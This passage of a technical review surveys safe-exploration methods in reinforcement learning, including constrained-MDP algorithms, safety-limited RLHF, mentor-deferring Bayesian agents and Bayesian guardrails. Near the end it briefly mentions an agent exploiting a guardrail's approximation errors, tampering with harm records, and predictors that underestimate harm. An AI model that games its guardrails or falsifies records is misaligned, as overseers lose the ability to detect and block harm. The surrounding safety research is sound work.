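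A second algorithm in the paper, SageDynX, explores only as much as it needs to earn a near-optimal reward. It also assumes the agent already has an accurate model inside the safe set. Its guarantee compares the agent only with policies the agent can reach by gradual changes from ones it knows to be safe, and only over a finite planning horizon. In simulations of a car with four state variables and a drone with six, an agent that didn't learn and one that explored fully before pursuing reward each had about ten times as much regret as SageDynX.

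Other recent methods for unknown dynamics require a safe controller or a prior model from the designer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) assumes a backup policy and a region where that policy keeps the system safe indefinitely. The learner may take an action only if the backup policy could then return the system to this region within N steps, with a small enough chance of failure. The sum of these chances over the run must not exceed the total risk the designer accepts. The theorem covers safety but doesn't guarantee that the learner explores enough to find a good policy. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) starts from a linear approximation that a controller can stabilise, and learns the nonlinear remainder during operation.

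In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) guarantee a near-optimal policy after a finite number of episodes. However, their agent gets a reset after each episode, and their safety limit applies only to the expected cost of an episode. They also assume a prior model good enough to certify that at least one policy stays below the limit with some margin.

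## Starting from a known safe policy in constrained problems

SafeOpt and SafeMDP never knowingly take an action that might be unsafe. A learner whose limit applies to an average can do so, as long as it does so rarely. The standard model for this is the constrained MDP. The agent acts in episodes of H steps, and each step brings a reward and a cost. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

maximise V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ τ,

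where V(π) is the expected total reward of an episode, C(π) is its expected total cost and τ is the limit.

For the cleaning robot, an episode is one day, and if the robot falls, the caretaker carries it back up that evening. A fall has a cost of 1 and ends the day's work, so C(π) is the probability of a fall. The limit on C(π) is 0.01.

### How slack pays for exploration

The designer supplies a safe policy that falls with probability 0.002 per episode. Its safety slack is 0.008, the distance between this cost and the limit. At the start of each episode, the robot tosses a biased coin. With probability λ it follows a policy it has never tried, and otherwise it follows the safe one. The robot knows nothing about the new policy, so it has to assume the worst possible cost, which is 1. The expected cost of the episode is then λ × 1 + (1 − λ) × 0.002, and this stays within the limit if

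λ ≤ (0.01 − 0.002)/(1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.008.

The robot can therefore use an untested policy in about 80 of every 10,000 episodes. Halving the slack roughly halves that number, and with no slack the robot can't try the untested policy at all.

As the robot collects data, it can rule out the worst case. If the highest plausible cost of the new policy is w, then w replaces the 1 in the denominator, and the permitted share rises.

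| Highest plausible cost of the new policy | Share of episodes in which the robot may use it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 8% |
| 0.02 | 44% |
| 0.01 or less | 100% |

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to problems where an adversary can change the rewards between episodes. It proves that the probability of running the new policy is always at least the slack divided by the largest possible cost.

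The limit holds only before the coin lands. If the coin selects the untested policy, the robot follows it for the whole episode and may be certain to fall.

### Staying within the limit in every episode

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, by Tao Liu and colleagues, proves that a learner can meet the limit in every episode and still approach the best policy. The theorem makes these assumptions:

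- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- Every episode starts afresh from the same distribution of starting states, whatever happened in the one before.
- The agent observes a noisy cost after every step.
- The designer knows a policy whose expected cost c₀ is strictly below τ. The basic version also needs the value of c₀, but an extension removes this requirement.

A robot that can always stand still harmlessly has such a policy for free. The algorithm, OptPess-LP, works as follows in each episode:

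1. It estimates the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from its records. To each cost it adds an allowance for error, which shrinks as the agent gains experience of that action.
2. It uses these raised costs to compute a pessimistic cost for the safe policy. If the result is at least (τ + c₀)/2, the agent runs the safe policy.
3. Otherwise, it considers every policy with a pessimistic cost of at most τ, and runs the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward.

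With probability at least 1 − δ, the allowances cover all the errors at once. Every policy the agent runs then has a true cost no higher than its pessimistic cost, so its true cost is within the limit. An action the agent has never taken has a very high pessimistic cost, so at first only policies that rarely take it can pass, which has the same effect as the biased coin.

The slack also determines how much reward the agent loses through caution. Suppose the agent has to aim for a cost of τ − ε to allow for its errors, and the best policy costs exactly τ. A mixture of the best policy and the safe policy meets the tighter target if the safe policy's share is ε/(τ − c₀), because each unit of share lowers the cost by τ − c₀. An episode is worth at most H, so the loss is at most

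εH/(τ − c₀).

With a slack of 0.008 and an ε of 0.004, the robot has to spend half its episodes on the safe policy. The errors shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of episodes, and Liu and colleagues obtain a regret over K episodes of the order of

(H³/(τ − c₀)) · √(S³AK),

plus a term that barely grows with K. S and A are the numbers of states and actions. A comparable algorithm that lets its violations grow as √K has a regret smaller by a factor of H/(τ − c₀). For episodes of 10 steps and a slack of 0.008, zero violation therefore multiplies the bound on regret by 1,250.

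The first phase can also be very long. The proof shows that the agent has to run the safe policy in at most about H⁴S³A/(τ − c₀)² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. On a floor of 10 tiles with five actions, episodes of 10 steps and a slack of 0.008, this bound is about 780 billion episodes. The robot may start exploring much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### A hundred falls without a violation

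A robot that falls with probability 0.01 in each of 10,000 episodes has zero constraint violation but falls about 100 times. The chance that it never falls is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If the robot uses the biased coin and the untested policy always leads to a fall, about 80 of the falls come from trials of that policy and 20 from the safe policy.

A caretaker may accept this, but 100 falls are far too many if each one could kill someone. The designer could lower the limit τ, but it would have to be about one in a million to keep the chance of any fall in 10,000 episodes to about 1%. If the safe policy again uses a fifth of the limit, the slack is 0.0000008. The expected number of episodes with an untested policy is then 0.008 over the whole run, so the robot almost certainly never tries one.

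As long as the robot has to assume that a new policy leads to a fall, the expected number of trials of new policies cannot exceed the expected number of falls the designer accepts. If a fall is catastrophic, that number has to be close to zero, so the robot can learn about a new policy only indirectly, from what it observes while following the safe one.

The theorem from Liu and colleagues also depends on resets, because a permanent fall would end the run.

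### Violations that cancel across episodes

Liu and colleagues also consider a designer who knows that some policy has a cost of c₀ but not which one. In episode k, their second algorithm tightens the limit by a margin that shrinks roughly as 1/√k. Over K episodes the margins add up to about √K, enough to offset the estimation errors, so the total violation stays below a constant however long the run. However, the theorem adds up overshoots and undershoots before setting a negative total to zero, so a robot can make up for dangerous early episodes by being very careful later.

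This algorithm belongs to the primal-dual family, which penalizes the agent for each unit of cost. The penalty rises when the estimated cost exceeds the limit, making the agent more cautious, and falls when the cost drops below the limit, so the agent takes more risks. These corrections cause the swings around the limit described earlier.

Müller and colleagues damped the oscillations by adding two terms, one that rewards randomness in the policy and one that pulls the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the constraint, towards zero. They compared this version with the standard algorithm in a randomly generated environment with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. The standard algorithm kept violating the constraint, and changing its learning rate affected the frequency of the oscillations but not their size. The damped version settled on a safe policy. However, the researchers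 chose its settings by experiment, because the settings in the theorem would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit.

Their theorem limits the total violation without cancellation to the order of K^0.93. A total of V allows at most V/x episodes to exceed the limit by x or more. For x = 0.1, a bound of K^0.93 can't rule out that every episode does so until K reaches about 2 × 10¹⁴, even before constants are included. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and Castiglioni, 2024) reduced the growth to √K with another efficient primal-dual algorithm. For the same x, a bound of √K rules this out after 100 episodes, again before constants.

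The table gives the growth rates, with their values for a million episodes in brackets. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Total violation without cancellation | Total shortfall in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | K^0.93 (380,000) | K^0.93 (380,000) |
| Stradi and colleagues | √K (1,000) | √K (1,000) |
| *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* | Logarithmic | K^(5/6) (100,000) |

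The last algorithm keeps a safety margin that shrinks only as k^(−1/6). The sum of these margins over K episodes grows as about K^(5/6), the same rate as the shortfall in reward. The constants in the margin are large. On the 10-tile floor, if the safest policy has a slack of 0.008, the margin exceeds that slack for more than 10⁴⁹ episodes. No policy can meet the tightened limit during those episodes.

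A designer who can tolerate small violations can loosen the limit instead. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) analyses both choices. Under relaxed feasibility the learner plans with a slightly loosened limit, and under strict feasibility it plans with a tightened one, which reduces its reward somewhat.

Such bounds permit some violation because the agent starts without a safe policy and, as Müller and colleagues note, cannot avoid every violation without further assumptions.

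### Limits at every step

A limit on the expected cost of an episode lets the agent concentrate its risk. If the robot drives straight off the landing on one randomly chosen day in a hundred and never falls otherwise, it meets a limit of 0.01. A separate limit on every action would forbid this.

Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, studied limits of this second kind. Earlier algorithms had achieved zero violation of such limits, but only when given a safe action for every state or a set of safe transitions between states. Wei and colleagues assume that every state has a safe action but that the agent doesn't know which one it is. The agent therefore has to break the limit sometimes, and the theorem bounds the total excess, where steps below the limit don't offset steps above it.

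In episode k, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

Q − Z · max(g, 0),

where Q is an optimistic estimate of future reward, g is an optimistic estimate of how far the action's cost exceeds its limit, and Z is a penalty of at least k. Early in the run, most unfamiliar actions look safe, so the agent tries them freely. Once its data show that an action is unsafe even on an optimistic reading, the growing penalty makes the agent avoid it. The idea is to make the mistakes early, which is the reverse of starting with a safe policy and expanding slowly.

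If the costs are linear in d known features, the total violation is at most of order H√(dK). Wei and colleagues also proved that every algorithm has an expected violation of at least order √(HK) in some environment. This is consistent with the slower growth that Zuo and colleagues obtained for unsafe actions that exceed their limits by a fixed amount, because the worst environment can be different for each K.

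Wei and colleagues' agent crossed a 10 by 10 grid with hazards over 1,000 episodes of 15 steps. Each move had a 10% chance of taking the agent sideways. The agent earned about as much reward as a learner with no safety rule, with a much lower constraint cost. A primal-dual learner designed for episode limits made little progress towards the goal and had a higher constraint cost than Wei and colleagues' agent.

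Per-step limits do not rule out accidents either, because they apply to the average cost of an action. If the limit is a 0.1% chance of a fall per step, a robot that takes that risk on each of 10 steps falls in about 1% of episodes.

### Zero violation with several goals

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extended zero violation to agents with several goals, such as cleaning quickly and saving battery power. The designer gives each goal a weight, and the agent looks for a safe policy that suits those weights. The policy must also be one where no other safe policy does better on one goal without doing worse on another.

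The main theorems assume finite states and actions, episodes with resets, observed costs, and a known safe policy with known costs and some slack under every limit. In each episode, the algorithm proposes a new policy using optimistic estimates of reward and cost, so the proposal may be unsafe. It then computes the proposal's highest plausible cost and tosses the biased coin described above to decide whether to run it, using the safest setting that any of the limits requires. The first proposal picks actions at random. With the robot's numbers, the algorithm would run it with probability 0.8%.

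With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in the run meets every limit, and so does the final one. "Policy" here includes the coin toss. After K episodes, the final policy's shortfall is at most of the order of

(1 + φH) · H²S^(3/2) · √(A/K), where φ = d²/(slack)²,

plus terms that shrink faster. Here d is 1 for a limit on a single step and H for a limit on a whole episode. Because the slack appears squared, halving it quadruples the main term when the slack is small. The agent then needs 16 times as many episodes for the same guarantee.

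A second algorithm explores before the designer has chosen any weights. It can then compute a safe policy for any weights the designer picks, without further trials.

Li and colleagues then weaken the assumption about prior knowledge in two stages. If the designer knows a safe policy but not its costs, the agent runs that policy until its average observed cost is clearly below each limit. For n limits, this takes at most

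1 + 8d² ln(4nK/δ)/(slack)²

episodes, with high probability. For one limit on a single step, a slack of 0.008, a δ of 1% and a run of 10 million episodes, the result is about 2.8 million. The agent still never exceeds the limit, since it only runs the safe policy during this time.

If the designer knows only that a strictly safe policy exists, the agent has to find one in an estimation phase. It runs two learning algorithms against each other. One chooses policies that reduce a weighted sum of the costs, and the other shifts the weight towards the costs with the smallest margin below their limits. The phase ends when the margin for every limit, summed over all episodes so far, clearly exceeds the possible error. The agent's safe policy is then to pick one of the policies from the phase at random and follow it for an episode. Some of these policies may be unsafe individually, because only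 their average has to meet the limits.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the total violation is at most d times the length of the estimation phase, with no violation afterwards. This bound is constant in the length of the run, but it can be very large. For a limit on whole episodes on the 10-tile floor, with a slack of 0.008, the theorem requires a run of about 78 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, to ensure that the phase ends in time. The robot might fall in every episode of that phase, so the bound doesn't protect against permanent falls.

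The theorems also cover what the paper calls stepwise safety, a limit on the expected cost at a particular step, averaged over all the states the agent might be in by then. A limit of 0.01 at the fifth step would allow an action that always causes a fall, provided the robot can take it at that step in only 1% of episodes. Wei and colleagues' limits would forbid that action. Li and colleagues prove all these results but report no experiments.

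### Learning from human judgements

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the outputs of a system such as a language model, and training adjusts the system to suit their judgements. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, require every policy run during training to meet a set of harmlessness limits. This includes the slightly altered policies the method uses to test which changes are improvements.

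Each limit sets a minimum for an average harmlessness score, and the margin is the amount by which a policy exceeds it. The agent never sees the scores. It sees only yes-or-no answers, either about whether one output is acceptable or about which of two is better. The method maximises

helpfulness + η × (the sum of the logarithms of the margins),

where η is a small positive number. A logarithm falls without limit as its argument approaches zero, so the second term pushes the policy away from the boundary. Each update has three steps:

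1. The method estimates the margins from judgements of single outputs and subtracts an allowance for error.
2. It alters the policy's parameters slightly in many random directions, and asks evaluators to compare the altered policies' outputs with the originals. Both outputs in a pair come from the same random seed, so most of the difference between them is due to the alteration.
3. It changes the parameters in the direction that looks best, by an amount small enough that no margin can lose more than half its value.

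The safety theorem relies on these assumptions:

- The designer knows a starting policy that meets every limit with some margin, such as a carefully trained reference model.
- The probability of each answer depends on the underlying scores through a known formula.
- The designer can control the random seeds.
- Small changes to the parameters have a limited effect on the policy's behaviour.
- Near the boundary, some direction of change always improves all the nearly exhausted margins at once.

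The last assumption has to hold for every possible setting of the parameters, which would be hard to check in a neural network.

Under these assumptions, every policy that the method runs stays within the limits with probability at least 1 − Tδ, where T is the number of updates. Each update depends on several estimates, and δ is the chance that at least one of them is wrong by more than its allowance. Adding this chance over T updates gives Tδ. With δ at 1% and 300 updates, Tδ is 3, so the theorem guarantees nothing. To limit the risk over the whole run to 1%, the designer must set δ to 1%/300, or about 0.003%. With one harmlessness limit, the stricter δ requires only about 1.9 times as many samples for the same accuracy.

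The number of judgements is a bigger obstacle. To come within about ε of the best safe policy, the method needs on the order of

ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷

human answers, where d is now the number of trainable parameters. For eight parameters and an ε of 0.1, this is about 330 billion, before constants and logarithms. The guaranteed margin also shrinks exponentially with the number of limits. With three limits, it is at best about 0.00001 × η, and the estimates have to be precise enough to detect it.

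Chen and colleagues first tested the method on a small artificial problem with six states, three actions and three limits, using 10 random seeds and 2,000 updates. None of the method's policies broke a limit. A primal-dual method that guarantees safety only on average broke at least one limit after 66.6% of updates when the judgements were fairly reliable, and after 68.9% when they were noisier. The primal-dual method achieved a higher reward, partly by running unsafe policies.

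They then trained eight parameters attached to a frozen language model, Qwen2.5-3B, for 300 updates with three random seeds. Other AI models scored its outputs, and a program turned the scores into noisy answers from 256 simulated evaluators. With one harmlessness limit, these settings imply about 157 million simulated answers per run.

| Method | Final helpfulness (2.39 at the start) | Updates that left the policy outside the limit | Lowest estimated margin |
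|---|---|---|---|
| Log-barrier method | 2.74 | 0% | +0.025 |
| Primal-dual method | 2.94 | 43.5% | −0.51 |

These results support the design of the method more than they support the theorem. In the artificial problem, the theorem's formula gives an error allowance of more than 40 for each margin, even with the larger sample size. The starting margins were between 0.26 and 0.52, so subtracting this allowance would have made them all negative and prevented the method from taking its first step. The experiments must therefore have used much smaller allowances than the proof requires. The margins are also averages over many outputs, so a language model with a positive margin can still give some harmful answers.

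## Bayesian learners that defer to a mentor

A safe policy gives a robot one way to stay safe but doesn't show which untested actions are also safe. A mentor who answers questions during the run can help with that, if the robot knows when to ask. A Bayesian learner uses probabilities to decide when to ask. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment it considers possible. After each observation, it multiplies each environment's probability by how likely the observation was in that environment, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior.

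### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy gives the agent one extra action, delegation. When the agent delegates, the mentor picks an ordinary action, and the agent sees which one it was and what happened next. The agent gets a single run without resets. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent knows the reward in each state.
- The agent has a list of N equally likely hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes how the environment works and how often the mentor takes each action in each state.
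- The mentor never enters a trap.
- In every state, the mentor has a probability above ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

The last two conditions have to hold under every hypothesis. They make any action the mentor might take a safe one, so the agent can learn about safety from the mentor's choices. It works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval of k steps, the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and adopts an optimal policy for it.
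2. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent takes the action itself. Otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates the posterior and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

### Two hypotheses and one possible trap

Suppose a robot repeatedly crosses a building, either by a long route that earns 0.5 per trip or by a shortcut over a dark landing that earns 1. Under the trap hypothesis, the shortcut ends in an open stairwell and the mentor never takes it. Under the safe hypothesis, the floor is solid and the mentor takes the shortcut on 20% of trips. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%, η is 5%, and the robot draws a new hypothesis for every trip.

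When the robot draws the trap hypothesis, it takes the long route without asking, because the mentor might do that under either hypothesis. When it draws the safe hypothesis, it plans to take the shortcut, so it delegates.

If the mentor then takes the shortcut, the probability of the trap hypothesis drops to zero, and the robot never needs to delegate again. If the mentor takes the long route, the probability of the safe hypothesis becomes

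(0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 44.4%.

After n delegations that all end in the long route, it is 0.8ⁿ/(1 + 0.8ⁿ).

| Delegations, all ending in the long route | Probability of the safe hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 44.4% |
| 5 | 24.7% |
| 10 | 9.7% |
| 13 | 5.2% |
| 14 | 4.2% |

After the 14th delegation, the robot discards the safe hypothesis and keeps to the long route. If the trap is real, the robot never falls. Its 14 delegations take about 101 trips on average, because it draws the safe hypothesis less and less often. If the shortcut is safe, the robot delegates about five times on average. In that case, the mentor has a 4.4% chance of taking the long route 14 times in a row, which would make the robot give up the shortcut.

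The mentor earns an average of 0.6 per trip when the shortcut is safe, while a robot that has seen the mentor take it once earns 1 on every later trip. The robot can earn the optimal reward even with a suboptimal mentor because it needs the mentor only to show which actions are safe, and it works out for itself which is best. Kosoy points out that if every action is safe, even a mentor who acts at random can meet the conditions, but an agent that always delegates to such a mentor never improves.

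In this example the robot can only discard the safe hypothesis by mistake, which is harmless. With other evidence, it could discard the trap hypothesis when the trap exists. Suppose the robot feels a draught on 60% of visits to the landing if the stairwell is open and on 30% if it is not. Six visits without a draught, before it first delegates, would reduce the probability of the trap hypothesis to 3.4%. The robot would then discard that hypothesis and take the shortcut without delegating, with a 3.4% chance of falling. In general, the chance of discarding the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1), averaged over the hypotheses. If η were lowered to 0.1%, the robot would need 13 such visits instead of six to discard the trap hypothesis, and it might delegate up to 31 times instead of 14.

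### The regret bound

Let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon and A the number of actions. On a scale where the best possible total is 1, the average regret over the hypotheses is at most a constant times

ηN + t/k + √(k ln N/(hη)) + (k ln N/(hη²)) × (1/ε + A).

The first term covers the chance of discarding the true hypothesis. The second covers nonfatal errors, where t again measures how sharply the value of a state changes with γ. The third is the loss from following wrong hypotheses, and the fourth is the loss from leaving decisions to a suboptimal mentor.

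The number of delegations is limited because the agent learns from each one. It delegates only when its remaining hypotheses disagree about what the mentor might do, and it discards a hypothesis only after that hypothesis's probability falls below η. Seeing the mentor's choice therefore gives the agent information on the order of ηε or more. The agent starts with ln N of uncertainty, so it delegates at most about ln N/(ηε) times on average. In the shortcut example, the constants in the proof give a limit of about 176 delegations, well above the actual number of 14.

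With the best choice of η and k, the share of reward lost falls as h^(−1/4) and the number of delegations grows as h^(1/4). A horizon 10,000 times longer cuts the lost share by a factor of 10 and requires ten times as many delegations. The total loss still grows, as h^(3/4), so the regret is sublinear. The upper bound on the risk of a trap shrinks as h^(−1/4), because η does too.

With ten hypotheses, five actions, ε = 0.1 and t = 10, the bound is uninformative until the horizon exceeds about 380 million steps, ignoring constants. This threshold grows at least as fast as N⁶, where N is the number of hypotheses, so doubling N multiplies it by more than 64.

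### Planning for the worst plausible environment

The agent in Cohen and Hutter (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, can consider any countable set of environments, including every environment that a program can simulate. It does not need a short list of hypotheses or a finite set of states. Its prior must give some weight to the true environment and to the mentor's true policy.

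At each step the agent ranks the environments by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds β. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those environments. If the trap hypothesis has a posterior probability of 3.4%, an agent with a β of 0.95 ignores it, because the safe hypothesis alone covers 96.6%. With a β of 0.99, the agent keeps both hypotheses and values the shortcut at zero.

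An agent this cautious explores very little, so the mentor must explore instead. The agent samples an environment and a model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates the reward that mentor would get there. It defers if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is zero.

The safety theorem concerns unprecedented events. An event is a set of histories, each ending in an action, and it happens when the agent's own history matches one of them. It is unprecedented if it has never happened before. The theorem states that the agent's own actions never cause a given unprecedented event, over the agent's whole life, with probability at least

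1 − (1 − β)/(cw),

where w is the prior probability of the true environment and c depends on the event. The event has to be simple enough for the agent's models to detect, but the designer doesn't need to describe it or even think of it. The argument has four steps:

1. Imagine a twin of the true environment that behaves identically until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. The agent's set of environments includes this twin, with a prior probability of cw.
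2. Until the event happens, the two make the same predictions, so the twin's posterior probability stays at c times that of the truth.
3. The chance that the posterior probability of the truth ever falls to a fraction 1/m of its prior value is at most 1/m. If β is close enough to 1, the agent therefore probably never drops the twin.
4. While it keeps the twin, any plan that causes the event immediately has a worst-case value of zero. The agent picks another plan or, if every plan is worth zero, asks the mentor.

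The proof that curiosity destroys or incapacitates an agent used the opposite twin, one with maximal reward after the untried action.

The bound requires extreme pessimism. With a w of 1% and a c of one in a thousand, a β of 0.95 gives no guarantee, and limiting the risk to 1% takes a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent starts with a much higher w. If w rises to 50%, a β of 0.999995 is enough to limit the risk to 1%.

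The guarantee also covers only the first occurrence of an event, so once the mentor has caused it, the agent could cause it again. The mentor has to be safe but doesn't need to be able to recognise danger. A mentor may avoid danger because a dangerous sequence of actions is too complicated to carry out by chance.

With probability 1, the agent's reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of deferring falls to zero. The paper gives no rate for either. It does show that the agent does more than imitate the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5, the agent picks heads more than half the time in the long run, however close β is to 1.

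### Mentee and Golden Handcuffs

In their paper on curiosity, Cohen and colleagues proposed Mentee, an agent that is more likely to defer to its mentor the more it expects to learn from watching. Its prior has finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of deferring tends to zero. Its reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

The rest of the time, Mentee maximises its average reward over the posterior. If p is the probability of the trap, taking the shortcut forever is worth 1 − p on average and the long route is worth 0.5, so Mentee would take the shortcut whenever p is below 50%. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe and that it may destroy itself while pursuing reward.

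Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, keep the averaging but change the rewards the agent considers possible. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −L. An agent used to good rewards then believes it could lose much more than it could gain by trying something new. If the trap means a reward of −L forever, the robot takes the shortcut only when p is below 0.5/(1 + L). This threshold is 4.5% when L is 10 and 0.5% when L is 100.

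The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below. It also hands over control at random, less often but for longer stretches as time goes on. With γ = 0.9, the published schedule puts a mentor in control about 19% of the time around step one million and 3% around step one billion.

This design has a finite-time bound, which Cohen and Hutter's lacked. The agent can have several mentors, and the number of steps at which it does noticeably worse than the best of them grows slightly faster than T^(2/3). The constants are large. With one mentor, γ = 0.9, L = 10 and a prior weight of 1% on the truth, the bound on the summed squared shortfall is vacuous until about 42 billion steps. The safety theorem again covers simple unprecedented events. The agent's own policy does not trigger such an event before a mentor has.

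A designer who cares only about matching the mentor can drop rewards. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen and Hutter, 2021) describes an imitator that deliberately underestimates how likely the mentor is to take each action and uses the leftover probability to ask for a demonstration. An event that would have been unlikely with the mentor in charge then has a bounded probability under the imitator, and the requests rapidly become rarer.

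### Rollouts instead of a prior

A learner can also use outside help without a prior. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard and colleagues, 2019), the learner specifies a policy, and an outside source runs it and reports what happened. The learner requests these rollouts only when it needs them. In a large class of multichain MDPs, its regret over T steps, which the paper calls active regret, grows as √T, and the rollouts contain only on the order of log T transitions in total.

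How much safety a √T bound provides depends on how bad the irreversible action is. If a trap reduces reward by Δ per step, keeping ordinary expected regret near √T limits the chance of entering the trap early to at most about 1/(Δ√T). Over a million steps, this limit is 0.1% when Δ is 1 and 10% when Δ is 0.01.

A rollout also tests the learner's policy, whereas a mentor chooses their own action. If someone runs the rollout on a real robot and the policy leads to the stairwell, that robot falls. The method therefore suits cases where the outside source has a good simulator or spare machines.

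### Bounding harm when the true hypothesis is unknown

A guardrail is a check that blocks another system's actions if they look too dangerous. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked how a guardrail can limit the true probability of harm when the correct theory of the world is unknown.

The method ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. It then takes the highest probability of harm that any kept theory predicts as its estimate. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm at every step. The proof uses the same limit on how far the posterior probability of the true theory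 can fall.

Suppose four theories predict different chances that the shortcut causes a fall:

| Posterior probability | Predicted chance of a fall | Share of the combined probability so far |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1% | 100% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 33% |
| 9% | 40% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% |

The average prediction is 4.6%, so a guardrail that uses the average and blocks anything above 5% lets the robot proceed. With an α of 0.05, the cautious guardrail keeps the first three theories, estimates the risk at 40% and blocks the action. But if the true theory has a prior probability of 1% and the designer wants a δ of 1%, α must be below 0.0001. The guardrail then keeps all four theories and estimates the risk at 90%.

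The paper has a simpler rule for data drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The guardrail finds the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. Once there is enough data, this theory's prediction is at least as high as the true risk, though the theorem doesn't give the amount needed.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a ten-action bandit in which too high a reward causes an explosion and ends the episode. The agent considered 1,024 equally likely theories, so any guarantee requires an α below about 0.001. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent, and with α in between, the guardrail did about as well as simple averaging. Even a guardrail that used the true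 theory allowed many explosions when it permitted a 10% risk per action, since taking that risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

The data may also fail to show what counts as harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another might predict when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, no observation can distinguish the two theories. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both and treating tampering with the records as a harm in itself.

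*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a similar guardrail for advanced AI systems that would also raise a warning if an action is plausibly harmful under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address the separate risk that training produces a predictor that systematically underestimates harm. They prove that this is unlikely if dangerous predictors are rare and training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. The guarantee is relative to the posterior and excludes harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data. If the risk of a fall is 0.1% given the evidence, but the stairwell is in fact open, an honest predictor may still let the robot fall.

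### When the prior leaves out the truth

All these Bayesian guarantees assume that the prior gives some probability to a correct description of the world. Suppose the shortcut is safe when dry and deadly when wet, the mentor takes it only on dry days, and both of the robot's hypotheses ignore the weather. After the mentor takes the shortcut once, the probability of the trap hypothesis falls to zero. The robot is then certain that the shortcut is safe, so on the next wet day it takes it without asking the mentor and drives into the stairwell.

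A designer can add hypotheses about the weather, but the limits get worse as the list grows. The prior over all computable environments leaves out very little, but it may give the true environment a tiny weight. If the shortest description of the true environment is 100 bits longer than that of the simplest alternative, a prior that halves with each bit gives the true environment about 10⁻³⁰ times the alternative's weight. Cohen and Hutter's bound would require 1 − β to be even smaller.

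If the true theory is not among those the learner considers and the observations are independent, the posterior settles on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, as Bengio and colleagues note. Of the theories considered, these make the best predictions overall, but they can still be wrong about a rare danger.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that allows incomplete hypotheses, is an attempt to relax the assumption. A hypothesis could specify that the shortcut is safe when dry but not what happens when it is wet, and the agent would plan for the worst case. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first such reinforcement learning agent. It had lower worst-case regret than classical agents in an environment where some probabilities were unknowable. Because it handles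 only problems without states, it cannot yet represent a trap. Plaut and colleagues avoid the need for a prior by having the agent ask the mentor whenever a state is unlike those it knows.

### The cost of computing the posterior

Updating two hypotheses takes a few multiplications. If each of 20 tiles may or may not be a trap, there are about a million hypotheses, and for 100 tiles there are about 10³⁰. An agent can take shortcuts if the tiles are independent, but general environments lack this structure. Cohen and Hutter state that their agent is tractable only for very simple sets of models.

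Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate the posterior, but warn that the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit the network's errors. Finding the most cautious plausible theory is harder still, because the guardrail has to search for it before each action. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes tractable approximation of pessimistic Bayesian imitation as an open question.

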